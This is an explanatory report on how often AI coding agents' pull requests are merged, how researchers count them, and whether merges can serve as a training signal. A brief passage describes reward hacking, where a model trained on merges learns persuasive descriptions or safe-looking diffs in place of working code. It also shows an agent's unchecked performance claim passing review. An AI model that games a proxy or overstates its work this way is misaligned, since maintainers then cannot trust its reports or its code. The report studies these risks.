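# Merge rates of agent-authored pull requests as a feedback and training signal

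## What is an agent-authored pull request, and what does a merge record?

A pull request (PR) is a proposed set of changes to a software project's code. The project's maintainers, who have write access to the repository where its code and history are stored, can accept the changes by merging them or reject them by closing the request. Developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, have long used pull requests to review one another's work before it reaches code that other people depend on.

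Since the first half of 2025, a growing share of pull requests has come from AI coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Devin. *Agentic Much?* (2026) distinguishes agents from older code-completion tools, which suggest the next few lines while a person types, because agents can produce a complete pull request from a task description. An agent PR is a pull request in which an AI coding agent wrote most of the code, regardless of who requested the work.

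Anyone can see what happened to a pull request in a public repository, and it is usually either accepted or rejected. That makes merges a convenient way to compare agents, and AI developers could also train new models on them. Whether they should depends on how much they can infer about the code from a merge.

GitHub's annual report on platform activity, *Octoverse* (2026), found that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the September total for these pull requests at 110 million, about six times the March number. GitHub said that activity picked up around June and mentioned better models, wider agent tooling and cloud execution, but did not attribute the rise to any one of them.

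These figures imply roughly 108 million pull requests in total in March and at most 275 million in September. Pull requests without a detected agent therefore grew too, from about 90 million to perhaps 165 million. Some of those may also be agents' work. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect and treats the figure as a minimum. However, a pull request still counts even if a person completely rewrote the agent's first draft.

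GitHub also logged 1.3 billion merged pull requests from people and agents in the year to 30 September 2026. Its totals generally include private repositories, which outside researchers cannot see. *AIDev* (2026) describes the main public dataset of agent PRs, which held 932,791 in its early 2026 release. A later version has 2.7 million, a small fraction of the number agents started in September alone.

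### From task to decision

An agent PR begins with a person's request. For example, a person can assign an issue (a bug report or feature request in the repository) to Copilot's cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers, or type a prompt. According to GitHub, assigning an issue always creates a pull request, while a prompt by default produces only a branch, a separate copy of the code's history on which the agent can work without changing the main version. The person can inspect the branch, ask for changes and then open a pull request, or abandon the work.

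A failed attempt on an assigned issue leaves an unmerged pull request, while a failed attempt from a prompt may leave no pull request at all. The same agent could therefore have a higher merge rate simply because its users prefer prompts.

Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes what happens when someone assigns an issue to Copilot. Copilot creates a branch and immediately opens a draft pull request, which marks the work as unfinished. It then works inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, pushing commits (saved sets of changes) to the branch and updating the pull request's description as it goes. When it finishes, it requests a review from the person who assigned the task.

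The next step is normally continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on a proposed change. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that on Copilot's pull requests, these jobs do not start by default until a person presses a button to allow them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can remove this step with a setting that GitHub introduced in March 2026 (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A maintainer can therefore receive two pull requests with identical code, only one of which has test results.

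Then someone may review the change. If the repository requires approvals, they must come from reviewers other than the person who gave Copilot the task. Without such a rule, the person who ran the agent may be able to merge its work without anyone else reviewing it (a self-merge). Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's reviewing tool submit approvals that count towards the requirement, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

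A reviewer who wants changes can ask the agent for them in a comment or push commits to the branch directly. If the reviewer pushes commits, the merged code is partly human work, though the pull request still lists the agent as its author.

Finally, a maintainer merges the pull request, someone closes it unmerged, or nobody acts and it stays open. Merging brings its changes into the target branch, usually the project's main one.

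*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes a case from cal.com, an open-source scheduling project. A function that works out free time slots was taking about six seconds when it had hundreds of date ranges to process. Devin's account opened a pull request that replaced a slow nested loop with a faster lookup, and its description claimed that this cut the time to about 70 milliseconds, "85x faster". The agent also added a performance test that failed if the function took longer than two seconds. Three minutes later, a maintainer suggested lowering that limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the pull request about an hour after that, and the first merged it immediately.

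This merge is well documented by the standards of agent PRs. It has a measurement, a new test, a comment on substance and an approval from a second person. But nobody in the thread reported re-running the measurement, and the new test can't confirm the result. Its limit is one second, so it would catch a return to the old six seconds, but code several times slower than the 70 milliseconds Devin described would also pass.

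### What the merge record contains

For each pull request, GitHub's public API provides the times it was opened, closed and merged, and an identifier for the commit the merge produced. It also shows which account merged the pull request and which commits were included. If a pull request has a merge time, a maintainer merged it. If it has only a closing time, somebody closed it without merging, and if it has neither, it is still open.

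*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) takes its outcomes from these timestamps, for 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. (Users star a repository to bookmark it, so stars are a rough gauge of popularity.) Dividing the number of merged pull requests by some total gives a merge rate. The rate can change a good deal depending on whether the total is all the pull requests that agents opened, all that were ready for review, or only those that someone has merged or closed, called decided pull requests.

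AIDev adds the title, the description and the name of the agent, and for repositories with more than 100 stars it also includes the comments and the reviewers' verdicts. It offers no way to tell whether an agent submitted a pull request on its own initiative or because a person told it to, so *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* has to treat the two alike.

Two larger things are missing from the record. The first is the reason for the decision, which GitHub does not require maintainers to give. Among 1,262 agent PRs intended to make software faster, Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections. A pull request closed without explanation might contain a bug, duplicate a colleague's fix, or propose a feature that nobody wanted.

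The other is whether anyone ran the code. CI leaves a trace when it runs, but a maintainer who downloads the change and tries it for an hour leaves none unless they mention it. On GitHub that merge looks just like one from a maintainer who skimmed the description and pressed the button. (This cuts both ways. Silence in the cal.com thread does not prove that nobody checked the speed-up.)

GitHub nevertheless offers merges to its customers as a measure of outcomes. Its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists the number of merged Copilot pull requests and the median time to merge among the figures that administrators can follow, and recommends them for tracking adoption and throughput. They are reasonable measures of both, but not of correctness.

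### Acceptance before coding agents

Researchers were studying why maintainers accept or reject pull requests long before agents wrote any. *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) examined 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 projects. Maintainers had accepted 72% of them. The study used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a pull request, its author and the project was associated with acceptance when the others were held constant.

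A social tie had the strongest positive association with acceptance. The odds of acceptance were 2.87 times as high when the author was a GitHub follower of the person who closed the pull request, but only 1.17 times as high when the pull request included tests. For a pull request with a 72% chance of acceptance to begin with, the social tie would raise the chance to about 88%, and tests would raise it to about 75%. The odds were also higher for official collaborators (1.64 times) and for authors with more earlier activity in the project (1.36 times for each standard deviation). Pull requests with long discussions were less likely to be accepted, except when the author had a history in the project, in which case the number of comments made almost no difference.

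These results show that acceptance carried a lot of information about the author and the project, in addition to any it carried about the code. They don't show favouritism, because people who follow each other may already work together, and an insider is more likely to know what the project needs. The measure of testing was also crude, since it only checked whether the path of any changed file contained the word "test". Research on rejections also suggests that more than the code matters. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) reviews this literature and reports that technical reasons account for only a small minority of rejections.

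Before today's agents, automated contributors were mostly simple bots that did narrow chores, such as updating the outside libraries a project relies on. Qi and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which maintainers merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of humans'. The bots did different work from humans, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to prejudice. For example, when a newer update replaces an older one, the older one's pull request is closed even if nothing was wrong with it.

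### How an outcome becomes a training signal

A merge is an event in a database, and there are three main ways to use it to change how a model writes code.

The most direct method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward attempts become more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from running tests. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the model writes programs and a sandbox (an isolated environment) runs them and returns a pass or a fail. Even this limited feedback can improve a model's coding.

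A common algorithm of this kind, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt $i$ gets a score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward of the group and $s$ the standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average is 0.25, the two successes score about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. Training then makes whatever the model did in the successes more likely, and whatever it did in the failures less so.

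Merges could replace tests, with a score of 1 for a merged pull request and 0 for a closed one. The arithmetic would stay the same, but collecting the scores would be much less practical. A sandbox can grade eight attempts at a task, whereas a maintainer may take days to review one and will not welcome eight versions of it.

Fine-tuning on filtered examples avoids the wait by using decisions that people have already made. A developer collects old pull requests, throws out the ones that maintainers did not merge, and trains the model to imitate the rest. The model is not trained on the rejected code, so it learns nothing directly about what to avoid. It is also trained to imitate any poor changes that maintainers merged.

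The remaining option is to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability $p$ that a maintainer would merge a given pull request. The penalty during training is $-\log p$ if the maintainer merged it and $-\log(1-p)$ if not, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Once trained, the model can score any number of new attempts in place of the maintainer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. Their model, a "critic", learns from scarce and noisy real-world outcomes and from 24 features of how an agent behaved while working with a person. They propose it as a reward model for reinforcement learning and also used it to select training examples, so one set of outcomes can be used for all three routes. To test the critic, they had it choose the best of eight attempts at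 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with hidden tests. On the problems where the choice could make a difference, it beat a random pick by 15.9 points.

*ExecuCritic* warns, however, that a critic can be confident and wrong, and that in most current systems the model writing the code never learns when to discount the critic's advice. If the critic supplies the reward, the coding model is trained on the critic's mistakes too.

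However it is used in training, a merge is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the correct and useful change that people want. A model trained on merges learns to do whatever gets code merged, which could include writing persuasive descriptions or diffs that look safe at a glance, as well as code that works. Raising the reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure is called reward hacking.

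## How often are agent pull requests merged?

Maintainers of popular open-source repositories merged about 71% of the pull requests that the five main agents opened in the first seven months of 2025. The rate was 43% for Copilot and 83% for Codex, with the other three in between. Figures for late 2026, which cover all of public GitHub, run from 68% to 91%. These numbers depend so heavily on how researchers find and count pull requests that two reasonable methods can rank the same agents in a different order.

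### The datasets

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the first version of AIDev in July 2025. That version contains 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories and runs to 22 June 2025. Codex opened 90% of them, although OpenAI had launched it only five weeks before that date. The early 2026 release contains 932,791 pull requests and runs to 1 August 2025. Version 4, which Qi and colleagues used, contains 2.7 million, runs to 24 October 2025 and adds a sixth agent, Google's Jules.

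Most research on merge rates uses only a small part of this, a subset from popular repositories called AIDev-pop. In the early 2026 release, that means the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars, or 3.6% of the total. (In the first version, the same name referred to 7,122 pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, so results for "AIDev-pop" aren't always comparable.)

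Agents do most of their public work outside popular repositories. For *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, with no minimum number of stars for the repositories. Codex alone opened around 1.1 million pull requests in those months, so they took small samples at regular intervals and capped the number per day. This gave them 14,000 to 21,000 pull requests from each of five agents and a similar number from people. About 75% of the Codex pull requests and 52% of the Claude Code ones were in repositories with no stars. Only 2.4% of the Codex pull requests and 10.4% of the Claude Code ones were in repositories with 100 or more stars, compared with 25% of the human ones.

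The main source of newer figures is a daily index by the research group Amplifying. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the index had attributed 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to 22 agents by 30 November 2026. Claude Code accounts for 83% of that total, but this share is a poor guide to which agent does more work. The index counts Codex in pull requests and Claude Code mostly in commits, and one pull request can contain dozens of commits.

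### How researchers recognise an agent's work

All of these datasets find agent pull requests by searching for traces that the agents leave. Devin and Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Copilot work on branches whose names begin with "codex/", "cursor/" or "copilot/". Claude Code usually adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the pull request's text.

A bot account is the most dependable of these signals. Anyone can start a branch name with "codex/", and users can delete Claude Code's attribution line or turn it off. A squash merge, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one, can also remove the markers in individual commits.

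Some agent work can't be identified from public data because it appears under the developer's name. This happens when a developer runs Codex from the command line on their own computer, and until 2026 it happened with most work in Cursor's editor. The datasets also leave out private repositories, and Amplifying warns that this hides much of the use of Copilot and Devin, which are sold to companies.

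Outsiders probably fail to identify a lot of agent work. Amplifying found a public agent signal on 17.8% of 1,990 pull requests it sampled up to late November 2026, but on 30.1% of October's public pull requests across the 32 programming languages it tracks. GitHub's own figure for September was more than 40%. These figures cover different populations, so the differences between them can't be used to calculate how much agent work is missed, but they are consistent with a large amount.

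Unidentified agent work also contaminates the comparison group. Researchers usually count a pull request as human if it shows no sign of an agent, which *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) describes as an inference by exclusion. If some "human" pull requests were written by Claude Code and had the marker removed, human and agent pull requests will look more alike than they are.

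### The missing Copilot and Jules pull requests

Attribution can also fail suddenly. For the week of 23 November 2026, Amplifying counted 170 pull requests from Copilot's agent and 9 from Jules, both down at least 99% from four weeks earlier. In early May, Copilot's agent was opening about 43,000 a week.

Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real because its numbers are exact counts of a bot's activity rather than estimates. But if GitHub changed the account or workflow that Copilot uses, the count would collapse even if nobody had stopped using it. It would also be odd for the users of two competing companies' agents to leave in the same month. The accompanying commentary says that Copilot's counts have "halved since December", but they fell from 45,000 a week to 170, so that sentence was probably written before the collapse.

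Something similar happened in November 2025, when Amplifying had to retire the signal it used for Codex. Codex briefly seemed to disappear from GitHub until a replacement signal restored it. The cause this time is still unknown, and a change to the products could also explain it. But a break in attribution seems at least as likely as a mass departure, so the November counts aren't good evidence that developers have abandoned either agent.

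This kind of failure distorts merge rates less than counts, because it leaves out both merged and unmerged pull requests. The few that remain may be unusual, though.

### Choosing the denominator

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of all pull requests opened by each agent in AIDev-pop that were merged. Codex had the highest merge rate, at 82.6% of 21,799 pull requests, followed by Cursor with 65.2% of 1,541, Claude Code with 59.0% of 459, Devin with 53.8% of 4,827 and Copilot with 43.0% of 4,970. These figures describe 2025, as the data end on 30 July of that year.

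The overall merge rate was 71.5%, but this mostly reflects Codex, which opened 65% of the pull requests. Maintainers merged 6,010 of the 11,797 pull requests from other agents, or 51%.

The 71.5% also counts every open pull request as a failure. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* splits the same 33,596 pull requests into 71.5% merged, 21.6% closed without merging and 6.9% still open. Among decided pull requests, the merge rate is therefore

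$$\frac{71.5}{71.5 + 21.6} = 76.8\%$$

Using this figure for all pull requests means assuming that maintainers will eventually merge the open ones at the same rate as the others. The final rate could range from 71.5%, if they merge none of the open ones, to 78.4%, if they merge all of them.

Many of the open pull requests were new. Russo found that the last recorded decision in AIDev-pop came less than four hours after the last pull request was opened, so the agents' most recent pull requests had almost no time to be merged. This affects some agents more than others because their pull requests take longer to be decided. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, decided pull requests took a median of less than an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot.

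The choice of denominator can change which agent has the higher merge rate. The table below uses the outcomes that Li and colleagues reported for repositories with at least 500 stars. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Author | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Merged, of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
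| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 70.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54.3% |

Devin leads Copilot by almost 11 points when the total is all opened pull requests, but trails it by 4 points when the total is only the decided ones. Nearly all of Devin's pull requests had reached a decision, whereas 30% of Copilot's were still waiting. Cursor overtakes Claude Code for the same reason. (The Cursor and Claude Code samples are small, at 144 and 101 pull requests.)

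The merge rate also depends on the star threshold. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) included only decided agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of 11,048, or 61.3%, compared with 76.8% of decided pull requests at a threshold of 100 stars. If both figures come from the same release, maintainers of repositories with between 100 and 500 stars merged about 85%.

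Raising the star threshold lowers the pooled merge rate partly because it reduces Codex's share of the pull requests. In the first AIDev release, Codex opened 90% of all pull requests but 38% of those in repositories with at least 500 stars. Popescu and colleagues found that Codex's merge rate was roughly the same at every level of popularity, while Copilot's and Devin's were highest in moderately popular repositories. More popular projects may also be stricter.

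### Drafts and discarded attempts

Some of the differences in merge rates between agents come from when the pull request is opened. Copilot opens a draft early, so its failed attempts are recorded as pull requests. Popescu and colleagues note that with Codex, a person approves the work before the pull request is created.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and produce 60 changes worth merging. If the first agent opens a pull request for every attempt, its merge rate is 60%. If the second agent's users discard 30 of its 40 bad changes before opening pull requests, its merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. The agents are equally good, but the second one's merge rate excludes most of its failures.

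The searches behind AIDev don't exclude drafts, so Copilot's 43% includes abandoned drafts. A fairer comparison might include only pull requests that were ready for review. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available substitute. It uses 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev-pop that had at least one review or comment from someone other than their creator. All were in repositories with one of two common permissive licences.

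Copilot's merge rate in this group was 68.0%, compared with 43.0% in the whole of AIDev-pop. Codex's was 77.9%, slightly lower than in the full dataset. The gap between them shrank from 40 percentage points to 10. The filter biases this comparison because it also removes the many Codex pull requests that were merged without a comment, and the reviewer it requires could be a bot. Still, much of Copilot's apparent weakness comes from pull requests that were unfinished or got no response.

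### Task type

Maintainers merge some kinds of change much more often than others. In the group of pull requests that Pinna and colleagues studied, merge rates ranged from 84.0% for routine maintenance to 55.4% for performance improvements, with documentation changes at 82.1% and new features at 66.1%. A language model assigned the task labels from each title and description, so some will be wrong. However, Qi and colleagues checked each performance fix by hand in a later version of AIDev and found a similar merge rate of 57% among decided pull requests.

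Documentation may be easier for language models to write well. Reviewers may also be less demanding, because a poor paragraph doesn't usually break a program. We can't use merge rates to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a company could raise its agent's merge rate by encouraging customers to use the agent for documentation.

Pinna and colleagues conclude that task type is a dominant influence on acceptance, and sensibly recommend accounting for it when comparing agents. However, differences in task mix don't explain the large gaps between agents' merge rates in AIDev-pop. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) gives the number of pull requests and the merge rate for every combination of agent and task. By those figures, if Copilot had kept its own merge rate on each type of task but received Codex's mix of tasks, its overall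 rate would have been about 43%, the same as its actual rate. Codex did more documentation, but it also did far more work on tests, where Copilot's rate was only 37%.

The gap in merge rates between Codex and Copilot exists within each type of task. For new features, the merge rate was 81% for Codex and 38% for Copilot. For bug fixes, it was 82% for Codex and 42% for Copilot.

The ranking of agents within a task still depends on which pull requests researchers count. Across all of AIDev-pop, the merge rate for new features was 81% for Codex and 57% for Claude Code. Among pull requests with an outside review or comment, Claude Code had the highest merge rate for features of all five agents, at 72.6%, but that figure is based on about 70 pull requests, and the difference was not statistically significant.

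### Adjusting for the repository

Agents also work in different repositories, some of which merge almost everything. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) tried to correct for this in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They collected 220,612 closed pull requests, up to 20 November 2025, from 489 Python repositories with more than 100 stars. Agents opened 9,428 of these pull requests, and maintainers merged 7,293 of the agents' pull requests (77.4%).

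The study then estimated the probability $p$ of a merge with the model

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{agent}} + \beta_{\text{quarter}} + u_{\text{repository}}$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a merge. The right-hand side has a baseline, an effect for each agent, and an effect for the stage of the repository's experience with agents, which the study divided into four equal periods. The last term, $u$, represents how readily the repository merges agents' work in general. Setting $u$ to zero, its average, gives an estimate of how each agent would do in a typical repository.

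The adjustment moves Claude Code ahead of Codex. Codex had by far the highest unadjusted merge rate, at 90.0% (5,451 of 6,057 pull requests), compared with 75.8% (166 of 219) for Claude Code. The adjusted rates are 84.3% for Claude Code, 73.5% for Codex, 63.9% for Cursor, 59.6% for Copilot and 43.0% for Devin. This implies that a large share of Codex's pull requests went to repositories that merge pull requests unusually often.

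Claude Code's lead over Codex could be due to chance ($p = 0.18$), but its leads over the other three agents were statistically significant. The adjustment is also limited, because most of the model's information about the difference between two agents comes from repositories that used both. The study's counts imply that at most 60 of its 489 repositories had pull requests from more than one agent. In the rest, it is hard to tell whether a high merge rate reflects a good agent or a lenient repository.

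The problem is worse for agents than for people. Russo compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 repositories. After controlling for factors such as the size of the change and the popularity of the project, differences between repositories accounted for 27% of the variation in rejection for agents and 13% for humans.

These shares imply that moving to a repository that is one standard deviation stricter roughly triples the odds of rejection for an agent pull request and doubles them for a human one. For example, if a typical repository rejects 20% of each, the stricter one would reject about 43% of agents' pull requests and 33% of humans'. A merge rate pooled across repositories is therefore partly a description of where an agent's users happen to work. (A repository's earlier experience with a particular agent matters too.)

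### Agents and people in the same repositories

Comparisons between agents and people have the same weakness unless both sets of pull requests come from the same repositories. In the mostly unpopular repositories that Popescu and colleagues sampled, Claude Code and Codex pull requests were merged at higher rates than human ones, and Copilot's and Devin's at lower rates. But the human pull requests came from different projects, which had more stars, so the higher rate doesn't show that maintainers preferred Claude Code's work to a person's.

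When studies compare people and agents in the same repositories, people usually have the higher merge rate. In the first AIDev release, 76.8% of all pull requests opened by humans were merged, 11.5 points above Codex's rate and about twice Copilot's. Some of that gap arose because most of the agents' pull requests were only weeks old and had less time to be merged, while the human ones dated from any point in 2025. Counting only decided pull requests narrows the gap with Codex to 7 points. In the Python repositories, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found human rates of 84% to 86% in each of the four periods, compared with 77.4% for all the agents together. Codex's unadjusted rate of 90.0% was higher than the human rate, but its pull requests also came disproportionately from lenient repositories.

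The most closely matched comparison of agent and human pull requests is in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of Claude Code. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, so they rejected the agent's work almost twice as often (16.2% against 9.0%). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that the human pull requests came from the same authors and projects, so the difference isn't due to Claude Code's users being less experienced or less trusted.

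This design can't control for which tasks people gave to the agent. The true gap is wider than 7 points if they gave it the simple tasks, and narrower if they used Claude Code for experiments they never expected to merge. The study found that many rejections came from circumstances like these, including pull requests people opened only to try something out.

Russo found that owners or members of a repository had started at least 44% of the agent pull requests, compared with 28% of the human ones. Social ties and standing in a project raised the odds of acceptance long before coding agents existed, so this might also be expected to give agents an advantage, which makes their lower merge rates more striking.

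Differences in follow-up time can also distort these comparisons. Russo collected the human outcomes in June 2026, eleven months after AIDev's agent data ended, so the human pull requests had longer to be merged. About 8% of the human pull requests decided by June 2026 had no decision yet when the agent data ended. Russo counted these as still open so that both groups had the same cut-off.

### From 2025 to late 2026

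Amplifying's latest merge rates are 91.1% for Claude Code, 84.7% for Codex and 67.6% for Copilot. Its *Devin* page reports that 70.4% of Devin's pull requests from 24 August to 18 October 2026 were merged (58,822 of 83,590). The index uses eight-week windows that end about ten days before the count, so most pull requests have had time to be merged or closed.

From left to right, the columns of rates in the table below come from Ehsani and colleagues, Pinna and colleagues, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, and Amplifying.

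| Agent | All opened, over 100 stars, to July 2025 | Closed after an outside review or comment, to July 2025 | Adjusted for repository, Python, to November 2025 | All public GitHub, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 73.5% | 84.7% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% | 63.9% | not reported |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 43.0% | 70.4% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |

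The first and last columns aren't directly comparable, so Claude Code's rise from 59% to 91% in little more than a year can't be attributed to better models alone, though the models certainly improved a great deal. The first column covers only repositories with more than 100 stars, while the last includes the personal projects where most agent pull requests are, and where self-merges are common. The first column also stops tracking the most recent pull requests within hours of their being opened.

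For Claude Code, differences in method could account for much of the change. Its merge rate in 2025 was 59.0%, 71.9%, 83.8% or 84.3%, depending on the study. The 59.0% comes from 459 pull requests, whereas Amplifying now counts 1.9 million a week. In the summer of 2025, Claude Code's rate across repositories of all sizes was already higher than the human rate. A real comparison would need a late-2026 rate for the same kind of repositories as AIDev-pop, and nobody has published one.

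Studies that track merge rates within a single dataset show less change. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated rates of 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7% over the four stages of a repository's experience with agents, with no statistically significant differences. Pinna and colleagues found stable rates for four of the five agents over the 11 to 19 weeks each was active.

The exception was Devin, whose merge rate rose by an average of 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from around 60% to around 80%. The weekly rate varied a lot, and a straight-line trend explained only about a third of that variation. Easier work doesn't seem to explain the rise, since new features made up a growing share of Devin's tasks. Customers could have learned to use Devin better, or its work could have shifted towards repositories whose maintainers were more willing to merge.

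*Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), from Devin's maker, Cognition, reports an even larger improvement, with 67% of Devin's pull requests merged, up from 34% the year before. It partly credits Devin's better understanding of large codebases. Cognition can see its customers' private repositories, but it doesn't say how many pull requests it counted, whether the total included open ones, or whether the customers were the same in both years.

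The direction of Cognition's claim fits the trend in AIDev, and its 67% merge rate is close to the 70.4% on public GitHub a year later. The level is less certain, because maintainers of popular Python repositories merged 38% of Devin's decided pull requests (512 of 1,355) over a period that ended within a week of Cognition's announcement.

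## Does a merge mean that someone checked the change?

A merge shows that someone allowed the change into the project, but it often leaves no evidence that anyone read the code. In popular repositories in mid-2025, a person took part in a recorded review of only 16% of agent PRs. Projects have since reviewed more of them, although the only reviewer is often the person who ran the agent.

### Different events behind the same record

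Several different events produce the same merge record. A maintainer who had no part in the change may read, approve and merge it. The person who ran the agent may merge it alone. GitHub may merge it automatically once the tests pass, if someone has turned that feature on. Someone may also repair the agent's code before any of these merges, so the merged code differs from what the agent submitted.

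Qi and colleagues describe two merges that received very different amounts of visible review. In ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, Copilot proposed a 37-line change to avoid creating unnecessary arrays. A maintainer pointed out that the code had no benchmark but thought the change looked straightforward to review, and the project merged it after 6.8 days. In assistant-ui, a library for building chat interfaces, Devin added caching to five functions that draw parts of the page. The project merged that change 19 minutes after Devin opened the pull request, and no human had commented on it.

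Merges by automated accounts are rare. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced who started and who merged 29,585 agent PRs from AIDev's popular repositories. Automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1% of those from Cursor, Devin and Copilot. This count probably misses most uses of GitHub's auto-merge feature, which lists the merge under the person who switched it on, so we don't know how many agent PRs were merged automatically after passing CI.

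### How often people review agents' work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of reviews. It covers all 33,596 agent PRs, merged and unmerged, in AIDev-pop (the version with a 100-star threshold). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI tools, and 15.9% had at least one human reviewer.

Codex probably accounts for most of the unreviewed pull requests. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of its decided pull requests went straight from creation to an outcome, without even a review request, compared with 37.6% for Claude Code and 34.6% for Cursor.

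The repositories also explain much of the low rate of human review. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent PRs with 5,574 human ones from the same repositories and found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent PRs and 30.8% of the human ones. Their counts imply that people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agent PRs in the remaining repositories.

However, about 26% of people's review comments on agent PRs were instructions to an agent, such as asking it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human PRs. The study sorted comments with text-matching rules, which agreed with a manual check 96.5% of the time.

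These review rates could be too low or too high. The study treated a pull request without review comments as unreviewed, but a maintainer may have read the code and approved it silently. It also counted a bare "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review, and someone can write that without reading the code.

The unreviewed group includes both pull requests that nobody took up and ones that someone merged unread. In the statistical model in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, receiving at least one review was more strongly associated with merging than any other feature. The reviews may not have caused the merges, since reviewers may choose to review changes that already look promising.

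Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. In five repositories that received pull requests from both, Qi and colleagues found that a third party approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Among those without third-party approval, 12% of the agent pull requests and 61% of the human ones were merged. In 88% of those human merges, the person who opened the pull request also merged it. Overall, about 8% of agent pull requests and 29% of human ones in these repositories were merged without a third party's approval.

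### When the reviewer is the person who ran the agent

Most agent-authored pull requests in AIDev-pop involved only one person. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 decided pull requests from Codex, Copilot and Claude Code between May and July 2025. Only 11.3% involved two or more people, and in just under 80% the same person was both the reviewer and a contributor of code. "Reviewer" appears to include anyone who merged or closed the pull request, so many of these cases could simply be self-merges.

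Projects have since become less likely to merge agents' work without human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull request histories of 2,860 repositories with at least ten stars for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. The share of merged agent PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the roughly 14% for PRs written by people.

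That improvement is smaller than it looks, because a comment from the person who ran the agent counts as a human review. The table below shows who reviewed merged pull requests in the average project.

| People in the review | Agent PRs | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
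| More than one person | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The first row is higher than the 12% for February 2026 because it covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.)

Whether agent PRs get more or less independent review than human PRs depends on whether we count the agent or the person who ran it as the author. If the person is the author, someone independent took part in reviewing 25% of agent PRs, compared with 48% of human PRs. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it can count as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent PRs rises to 66%.

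Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. When a merge is used as evidence about the code, the person who ran the agent seems to fall somewhere between the two. They didn't write the code, so they can notice mistakes as an outsider would. But if they misunderstood the problem when they wrote the request, they are likely to approve a solution with the same misunderstanding.

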